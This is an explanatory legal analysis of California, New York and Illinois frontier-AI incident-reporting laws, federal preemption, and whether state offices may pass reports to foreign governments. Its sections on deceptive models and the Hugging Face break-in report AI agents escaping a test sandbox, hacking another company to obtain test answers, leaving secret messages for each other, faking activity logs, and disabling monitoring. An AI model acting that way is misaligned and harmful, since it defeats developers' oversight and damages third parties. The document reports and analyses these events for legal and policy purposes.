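# US state AI reporting laws, federal preemption and the federal monopoly on foreign affairs

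## The question and the legal terms it turns on

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a state office. The laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An accident or attack involving such a model could easily hurt people in other countries, and their governments would have good reason to want the report. But the US Constitution leaves diplomacy to the federal government. Since 2025, some members of Congress and President Donald Trump have also been trying to displace state AI laws. Whether a state's incident report can lawfully reach a foreign government therefore depends on the limits on what a state may do abroad and the rules on when federal law overrides state law.

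### One incident, and who may tell Canada about it

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model (the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) from a laboratory in San Francisco and use them to attack a hospital network in California, and patients are hurt. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, this is a critical safety incident, which the laboratory must report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the laboratory must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Its report to Cal OES will give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Meanwhile, hospitals in Canada notice what appear to be the same attackers, and the Canadian government would like to know what the laboratory knows. The question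 is who may give it that information.

The laboratory could tell Canada, since nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from contacting a foreign ministry, though a company whose most valuable asset has just been stolen may be reluctant to. Cal OES will have the report on file, but it may send reports only to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, not to Canada. The federal government may certainly talk to Canada. However, SB 53 permits but does not require Cal OES to send it the report, so the officials with the clearest authority to tell Canada may never see the document.

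### States, the federal government and the Supremacy Clause

Cal OES is part of California's state government, not a regional branch of a federal agency. The Constitution sets up a system that *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Nolan, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes as dual sovereignty, in which each state has its own government alongside the federal one. Americans call this arrangement federalism. California's legislature can pass a public safety law without federal permission, under a general authority that courts call the police power. The federal government, at least in domestic matters, has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, expressly or by implication. Since the 1930s and 1940s, the Supreme Court has read those powers broadly enough to let Congress regulate much of the national economy, so the state and federal governments now often regulate the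 same companies.

When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause requires judges in every state to follow the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, regardless of state law.

The clause grew partly out of a diplomatic problem, according to *Article VI* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution. The Articles of Confederation, which governed the country from 1781 to 1789, had no such rule. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain prohibited impediments to the recovery of pre-war debts, but several states had laws that hurt British creditors, and it was unclear whether the treaty bound state courts. James Madison complained that federal law was merely "recommendatory". In 1796, after ratification, the Supreme Court held that the treaty overrode a Virginia statute that let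 people who owed money to British subjects clear the debt by paying the state treasury instead. One of the clause's earliest uses was therefore to stop a state from interfering with the nation's foreign relations.

Under the clause, only federal law can override state law, and much of the recent federal activity on AI has not taken the form of law in that sense. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law. Butler has the stronger argument on domestic regulation, unless Congress has given an agency authority to make binding rules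 on the subject. The law is less clear on foreign affairs, where the Supreme Court has sometimes let an executive agreement, which a president makes without the Senate's consent, override state law.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer written for Congress, divides it into express and implied preemption. Express preemption happens when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. For example, the Supreme Court reads ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, as displacing state laws that have a "connection with" or "reference to" the plans it covers (Thomson Reuters, *Supremacy Clause*). Implied preemption happens when Congress wrote no such words, but the structure and purpose of the federal law show that it meant to displace state law.

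Implied preemption takes two forms. Field preemption bars state rules on a subject, even helpful ones, when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for them. Nuclear safety is one such field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), an earlier edition of the same primer. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), for instance, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety law displaced state-law safety claims.

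In *Geier*, the Supreme Court held that the express preemption clause in a car-safety statute did not reach the plaintiffs' state tort claims, but it found that federal law preempted them by implication. So even if a federal AI bill lists the state laws it spares, courts may still find some of those laws preempted.

Courts have traditionally presumed that federal law does not displace the states' police powers. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court said this presumption holds unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". In 2016 the Court stopped applying the presumption to express preemption. The Constitution Annotated explains that the Court has also made exceptions for subjects that states have not traditionally regulated and those where the federal government has long had a significant presence. A rule that makes a California company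 report a danger to a California office looks like an ordinary use of the police power, though a federal lawyer might reply that states have no tradition of regulating frontier models. A rule about what California tells Canada is much further from a state's traditional business, so the presumption may well not apply to it.

So far Congress has passed no statute displacing the state reporting laws. If it did, the laboratory would no longer have to report to Cal OES, and Cal OES would have no report to share with Canada or anyone else. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, though this would be true without the clause. The act also has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stands as far as it can operate alone. The duty to file reports could therefore survive even if a court struck down some future provision for sharing them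 abroad.

### Who has the foreign affairs powers

The Constitution grants specific powers over foreign affairs but has no general clause on foreign policy. The Constitution Annotated's *Article II* (2022) describes how courts have handled questions the text leaves open. The president makes treaties with the Senate's consent, appoints ambassadors and receives those of other countries. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court concluded from these powers that the president alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognizes. Congress can regulate foreign commerce, impose a trade embargo, declare war, or refuse to pay for an embassy in a country that the president has recognized.

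The broadest statement of presidential power comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). A company charged with violating an embargo argued that Congress had given the president too much power by letting him impose it. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, disagreed. He reasoned that control over external affairs passed from the British Crown to the colonies collectively, as the United States, so the federal government would have it even if the Constitution never mentioned it. The president alone, he wrote, has "the power to speak or listen as a representative of the nation".

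The description of the president as the sole organ of foreign affairs in *Curtiss-Wright* does not by itself require Canada to ask the White House for the reports. The case was a dispute about how much power Congress may give a president, and no state was a party to it. The majority in *Zivotofsky* later observed that the description was not essential to the result in *Curtiss-Wright*. A Cal OES official who emails a report to the Canadian government also need not claim to represent the United States.

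Some limits on the states appear in the constitutional text. Annenberg Classroom's *Article I, Section 10* reproduces the main ones. A state may not enter into a treaty with a foreign nation, and under the Compact Clause it needs Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Courts developed other limits. Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations* describes a "dormant" foreign relations power, so called because it can restrain a state even when the federal government has not acted. Its scope remains undefined, and scholars dispute whether it has any basis in the Constitution.

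The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) notes that the Supreme Court has described the foreign affairs power as belonging exclusively to the national government. An 1840 opinion that Justia quotes went further and described one of the Constitution's main objects as "to cut off all communications between foreign governments, and the several state authorities". Read literally, that would bar even routine correspondence, such as Cal OES answering an email from the Canadian government.

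In practice, hardly anyone treats foreign affairs as exclusively federal. According to *State International Agreements*, a study of practice in the United States and Canada, US states often make agreements with foreign governments, including Canadian provinces, and almost never ask Congress to approve them. Congress and the executive branch have generally tolerated this and in some ways encouraged it. *Foreign Affairs Federalism* (2025), a law review article, cites a body of scholarship on the subject, including a 2016 book by Glennon and Sloane that calls national exclusivity a myth. This long practice suggests fairly strongly that the sweeping language overstates the rule, but it does not prove that the practice is constitutional, and a court could still disapprove.

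### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People arguing about states and diplomacy tend to conflate four things a state might do. The case of the stolen model helps distinguish them.

California can require a company, such as the San Francisco laboratory, to file a report with Cal OES. This requirement regulates a local business and involves no foreign government, and the main federal threat to it is the ordinary preemption described above.

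Suppose instead that Cal OES sends the Canadian government its file on the hospital attack once and asks for nothing in return. The Treaty and Compact Clauses fit this case poorly because neither side has promised anything. California's own list of permitted recipients is a more immediate obstacle. Even if the legislature added Canada to that list, the court-made limits would remain, and their exact reach is uncertain.

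Now suppose Cal OES and a Canadian ministry agree to send each other every report of a certain kind. California has then exchanged promises with a foreign power, and the question is whether Congress has to consent.

Finally, California might negotiate policy. Its officials could bargain with Canada over how dangerous a model must become before its developer has to switch it off, and over what each government will do in return. This comes closest to what presidents do when they make treaties, and the state's legal position is weakest here, especially if its officials claim to speak for the United States.

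The objection that states cannot conduct diplomacy has some merit when applied to negotiation, but none when applied to the duty to file with Cal OES. California's authority to collect reports from its own companies does not imply that it may trade them with other countries. The boundaries can blur in practice. If Cal OES sends Ottawa a report in March and another in June, and Ottawa sends two back, a judge might reasonably ask whether the officials have an unwritten agreement.

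### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

Broadband Breakfast gives the dates below for Executive Order 14365, the White House framework, Colorado's replacement law, the Federal Trade Commission's vote and the November 2026 entry.

- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor approves SB 53.
- November 19, 2025: Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Republicans in Congress are circulating new preemption language.
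- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's briefing.
- January 6, 2026: New York legislators introduce a bill to amend the RAISE Act.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework for AI.
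- May 14, 2026: Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act.
- June 4, 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on a policy statement that addresses preemption.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.
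- July 2026: Illinois's governor signs SB 315.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls for floor preemption, a federal minimum that would leave stricter state rules standing.

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes in January. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

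## What developers must report to California, New York and Illinois

The laboratory in the stolen-weights example must report to Cal OES because the attack hurt patients. If the attackers had hurt no one, the laboratory would not have to report, even though criminals had its model. These definitions are narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. They also largely determine what a foreign government could learn from a state office, because the office can pass on only what it has received.

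### Who must report

All three laws require incident reports from frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. In New York, the computing a developer uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify an existing model counts toward the threshold, so a company might reach it by modifying someone else's model.

Developers have this duty whatever their revenue, but revenue affects the penalties. New York's attorney general can seek a fine for a missing report only from a large frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law firm O'Melveny describes California's penalties as likewise applying to large developers. A smaller company that paid for such a training run would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these provisions if it failed to do so.

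The laws also apply to companies based outside the three states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, with an exception for academic research at the state's accredited colleges. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and so to practically every major frontier developer in the world. A French or Chinese company could therefore have to submit an incident report to a state office in New York.

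### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York use the same four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation whose purpose is to elicit it does not count.

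Two of these depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

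The New York text and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) both exclude some risks from the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Risks from lawful activity of the federal government do not count either. This last exclusion should keep some military and intelligence uses out of the reports and so remove one likely source of conflict with the federal government.

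Neither state's definition limits where an injury can happen. If thieves used the San Francisco laboratory's weights to attack a hospital in Toronto and hurt only Canadian patients, the laboratory would still have to report to California.

Amendments narrowed California's bill by limiting some categories of incident to events that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

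### What a report contains and when it is due

An incident report can be very short. Under the reporting section of SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, the San Francisco laboratory must give only four items: the date of the incident, a description, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. New York has copied this list, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar one in Illinois. Neither California nor New York specifically requires the technical traces of an attack or the countries it affected. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. A Canadian hospital trying to learn whether the same attackers are on its network might get little help from such a report.

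New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the report goes to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) and the state's attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's longer deadline will probably matter less once New York's law is in force, because a company that has already sent four items to New York has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending the same four to California.

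New York has the same 24-hour rule for emergencies as California. The "authority" a developer must tell may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be the office that takes ordinary reports. The wording does not limit the developer to American authorities. If the people in danger were in Toronto, the appropriate agency might well be Canadian, and the developer would then report directly to a foreign government. A careful company would also call the American police, since no court appears to have read the provision this way.

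Illinois's start date is less clear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring says the duty to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk, begins on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin on that date. A developer would be wise to prepare for the 2027 date.

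| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS office, within the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| Trigger | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | A critical safety incident, under a law modeled on the other two |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
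| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Enforcement by IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 for the act; January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks |

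Illinois will also require audit reports, which California and New York don't. Large developers must hire independent auditors every year and send the state a redacted copy of each report, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no accident has occurred. Companies often use models internally before the public can, and some of those models are much stronger than anything on sale. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the models the company is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

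The schedule is roughly quarterly. The California rule, quoted on Cal OES's web page for its reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. In New York, the developer may ask for a different schedule, but the DFS office has to agree to it. So a company could tell California that it will report every six months, if that is reasonable, but New York could refuse the same schedule.

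These summaries may reveal more than incident reports. An incident report covers one event and, except in the deception category, is filed only after harm has occurred. A summary can also describe what an unreleased model can do, or a near miss that hurt no one. New York also requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, so the developer's assessments should cover that risk. A foreign government worried about the next model would probably learn more from four such summaries a year than from a brief notice about the last accident. For the same reason, a state official would have more reason to hesitate before sharing a summary.

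The developer writes the summary, and neither statute prescribes its length or contents. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments has little to summarize. New York's law also doesn't define internal use, so a developer could argue that a test run doesn't count. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish their internal-use risk assessments, but amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

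### Reporting under a federal standard instead

California and New York both make allowance in case the federal government sets up its own reporting system. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard need not require reports to California, but it must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

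A developer that prefers the federal standard declares this to Cal OES. California then treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal ones. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law. Guidance documents are normally voluntary, but if a company opts into one, California's attorney general can enforce it against that company. Cal OES must withdraw its designation of the federal standard if the standard stops meeting the conditions.

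In the stolen-weights example, the laboratory could then report only to a federal agency, and Cal OES might never see the report. California would lose some oversight, but Canada could get the information more easily because the report would go first to the federal government, which conducts American diplomacy.

New York has a similar clause, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires a developer that uses a federal standard to send the DFS office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. New York would therefore have its own copy regardless of what federal authorities did with theirs.

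The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so state offices have little to designate for now. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left these clauses in place, each office would have to decide whether the act's definition of an incident was close enough to the state's.

### Stolen weights and deceptive models

In California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also isn't a materialized catastrophic risk unless someone uses the model to cause harm on that scale. For a foreign government, this is probably the worst gap in the laws, because stolen weights can cross a border in an afternoon and a warning is most useful before anyone has used them. If the thieves hurt someone a year later, the theft becomes reportable then, but the developer's reporting period starts only when it discovers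 the connection, which it may never do.

A model that deceives its developer outside a test is a better fit. This category requires no injury and comes closest to an early warning. However, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. New York's act also does not define "deceptive techniques". A coding agent that falsifies a log to hide a failed task is deceptive, but few companies would conclude that this materially increases the risk of 50 deaths.

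In a harder example, OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An agent that turns off its own monitoring has subverted its developer's controls. Whether it used deception depends on how it did so, and whether catastrophic risk rose materially depends on what else it could do while unmonitored. A cautious company would report such a case, but the statute probably gives a less cautious one enough discretion not to.

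### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The agents apparently broke in to get the answers to the test. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

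No report to Cal OES about the break-in is publicly known, but one could exist because such reports are confidential. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported in September 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

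Snow's conclusion is clearly right for most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its models, but no one is known to have died or been physically injured. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage appears to have been far less than $1 billion.

The deception category is more debatable. The law's exclusion covers only deception, and only during an evaluation meant to elicit deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which tested for hacking ability. Mission Local reported that an independent investigation found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers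 could reply that stealing test answers does not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could answer that this category concerns risk rather than harm, and that a model that hacks another company and covers its tracks has demonstrated considerable risk. The state's argument seems at least respectable, so Cal OES might have reached a different conclusion.

Some of the other incidents crossed borders. Mission Local cites Reuters as linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and notes that SB 53 did not cover that either. California's complaint alleges that the agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Those governments had an interest in finding out what had happened, but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any such attacks to California unless they involved an injury or a reportable deception.

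On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Its introduction accuses OpenAI of thwarting the attorney general's investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, but does not accuse it of missing a Cal OES deadline. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reported. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

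According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, California got its most striking figure about these incidents from an investigation rather than from the reporting system it had built for the purpose.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed in August broadening SB 53 to cover models in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The second change matters more because SB 53 already covers risks from developing a model and using it internally, but its requirement of injury or enormous damage excluded most of these incidents.

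Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards on November 18. The agencies may be able to demand more information from developers, but they can't change a statutory definition.

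### How the reporting channels have worked so far

The Cal OES portal is open and accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents, and SB 53 doesn't require them to be Californians, so a hospital in Toronto could presumably report an attack. Cal OES has to review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

It is hard to say whether the system works. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES does not have to produce its first anonymized report on incidents until 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated a different part of SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it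 could not confirm or deny any investigation.

New York's office has no comparable record, because developers do not have to report to it before January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November that registration had begun. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts for inquiries from the DFS office "or other governmental entities". The act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a foreign ministry could use those contacts.

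## Whom the state offices may tell, and what becomes public

State law largely settles whether state offices may send incident reports to foreign governments, before any constitutional question arises. California and Illinois probably do not allow it. New York's law might, but its wording is vague and no court appears to have interpreted it. Foreign governments can still read the safety documents that developers must publish, and from 2027 they should also be able to read short annual summaries of the incidents.

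### The sharing provisions

Section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code lets Cal OES or the state's attorney general send incident reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The wording in CounselStack's May 2026 copy of the code matches what the Legislature passed in 2025.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted) borrows this list. It lets the state's emergency agency or attorney general send incident reports to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies".

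New York does not list permitted recipients. Section 1422(5), as the New York State Senate publishes it, lets the DFS office send reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion". The discretion is almost certainly the DFS office's, because the sentence goes on to list factors that only a sender would weigh, such as the severity of the incident. Read literally, though, "their" could refer to the recipients.

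| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send reports | Cal OES or the attorney general | DFS office | IEMA-OHS or the attorney general |
| Who may receive them | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, governor, federal government, appropriate State agencies |
| Does the provision cover internal-use summaries? | No | Yes | No |
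| Does it cover reports from employees? | Yes | No | No |
| Weighing the risks of sending | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory |

All three provisions use the word "may", so no office has to send an incident report to anyone, although New York's office must consider sending it to the state's attorney general. The provisions also do not require an office to warn the developer before sharing a report.

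### Does California's list exclude everyone else?

Courts usually treat a list like California's as complete, under the principle of *expressio unius* (to mention one thing is to exclude others). California's Code of Civil Procedure supports this reading, since it forbids judges to insert into a statute what the legislature left out. The state agencies on the list must also be "appropriate", and that word would have no effect if Cal OES could send reports to anyone. And a state agency generally has only the powers that the law gives it, so Cal OES would need some other source of authority to write to Ottawa.

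The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, hosts the AI reporting portal. The law governing the center, which FindLaw reproduces, directs it to coordinate information sharing with local, state and federal agencies, tribal governments, utilities, universities, schools and nongovernmental organizations, but names no foreign partners.

The lack of foreign partners on the center's list does not seem to be a simple oversight. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025), which the governor approved four days after SB 53, amended the law governing the center to deal with AI. Its findings describe a federal guide to sharing information about AI security, and say the guide is meant to encourage collaboration with "international partners". Yet the bill added no foreign partners to the center's list.

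The case for a looser reading starts from the word "may". SB 53 permits Cal OES to send reports to four recipients and does not expressly forbid sending them to others. The same legislature wrote an express prohibition in Assembly Bill 979, which provides that certain information about cyber threats "shall not be transmitted or shared, except" with approved state employees and contractors. A lawyer for Cal OES could argue that the legislature would have used similar words in SB 53 if it had meant to restrict the office to those four recipients.

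SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, one of which is to keep "public authorities" promptly informed of risks to public safety. The legislature justified keeping the reports secret by saying that disclosure "to the public" could threaten safety or compromise the response to an incident, and a confidential message to the Canadian government is not disclosure to the public.

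The governor's inclusion in the list may also matter. Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, so it hardly needs statutory permission to tell the governor about an emergency. One could infer that the list merely reassures officials that some obvious kinds of sharing are fine or, equally, that the drafters were being thorough, in which case the absence of foreign governments is more significant.

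The legislative history is not much help. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the provision as permitting the two offices to transmit reports but names no recipients. A July 2025 analysis by the same committee shows that developers would originally have reported to the attorney general instead of Cal OES. Neither document discusses foreign governments.

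The list is probably exclusive. Construing a statute liberally can broaden a vague word, but none of the four recipients seems broad enough to include Canada. The contrast with Assembly Bill 979 is a fair point, but that bill had a different author and protects a different kind of information. A cautious lawyer at Cal OES would advise against sending the report, and the legislature could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the list.

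The same reasoning applies in Illinois, where the text may be slightly more restrictive. Because "State" is capitalized, "State agencies" presumably means agencies of Illinois, so the state may not even be able to send a report to New York.

### Warning Canada without sending the report

California's provision covers the transmission of reports, and a report is not the same thing as the facts in it. If a Cal OES official telephoned officials in Ottawa and described the attackers without sending any document, the official would not, on a literal reading, have transmitted a report. A court might well reject that reading because it would let anyone avoid the limit by paraphrasing.

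A public warning is a safer option. The cybersecurity center must warn "government agencies and nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. Cal OES says the center publishes alerts and advisories for federal, state, local and tribal governments, and shares them with private companies. If the center published an advisory about the hospital attack, with the network addresses and methods the attackers had used, Canadian hospitals could read it too. The advisory would probably help them more than the laboratory's brief report to Cal OES. The Canadian government would not learn from it which laboratory had lost its model.

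Assembly Bill 979 may complicate this. By January 1, 2027, the center must develop a "playbook" for sharing information about threats to and from AI. Contractors and vendors that provide AI services to the state will have to share some information under the playbook, and other companies may be able to do so voluntarily. Threat information shared this way is confidential "notwithstanding any other law", and may go only to approved state employees and contractors, so the center could not send it to the federal or Canadian government. If the laboratory described the attack to the center under the playbook and also filed an incident report under SB 53, California could give the federal government the report but not the laboratory's technical details, which might be more useful.

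### Does New York's phrase include foreign governments?

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, defines sixteen terms but not "governmental entity." The natural place to start is therefore the term's ordinary meaning, which covers a Canadian ministry.

The comparison with California supports the broad reading. New York copied much of SB 53 word for word but replaced the list of four recipients with a general phrase, presumably because its legislators wanted the DFS office to have more freedom than Cal OES has. If they had wanted to limit sharing to American governments, they could easily have said so, since another part of the same section refers specifically to "federal authorities".

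The factors the DFS office should consider are also open-ended. They include the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities". If the people who stole the San Francisco laboratory's model were still attacking hospitals in Toronto, all three would favor telling Canada.

But judges often assume that general words in a statute refer to domestic matters. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred people "convicted in any court" of a serious crime from having a gun. Gary Small had been convicted by a Japanese court. The Court held that "any court" meant any American court, partly because Congress had given no sign that it considered foreign ones. A New York judge interpreting a New York statute would not have to follow *Small*, but might find its reasoning persuasive.

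The Supreme Court has not always read general words this way. In *Pfizer Inc. v. Government of India* (1978), it held that a foreign government was a "person" that could sue under American antitrust law. The purpose of the statute seems to matter a good deal. According to the findings in S. 8828, the RAISE Act's reporting rules are meant to keep "public authorities" informed and to enable "the government" to monitor dangerous capabilities. "Public authorities" could include foreign ones, but "the government" sounds domestic.

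The sharing provision also exempts from New York's Freedom of Information Law any report that the DFS office sends to another governmental entity. This exemption probably protects whichever copies are in New York and has little to do with who may receive one. It may seem to favor the narrow reading, because the law applies only to New York's state and local agencies, so exempting a copy held by a Canadian agency would have no effect. But the same reasoning would rule out sharing reports with federal agencies, and it is hard to believe that the legislature meant to stop New York from telling the FBI about an attack.

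Another argument for the narrow reading is that judges prefer to interpret a statute in a way that avoids a serious constitutional question. Letting a state financial regulator send security reports to foreign governments might raise one.

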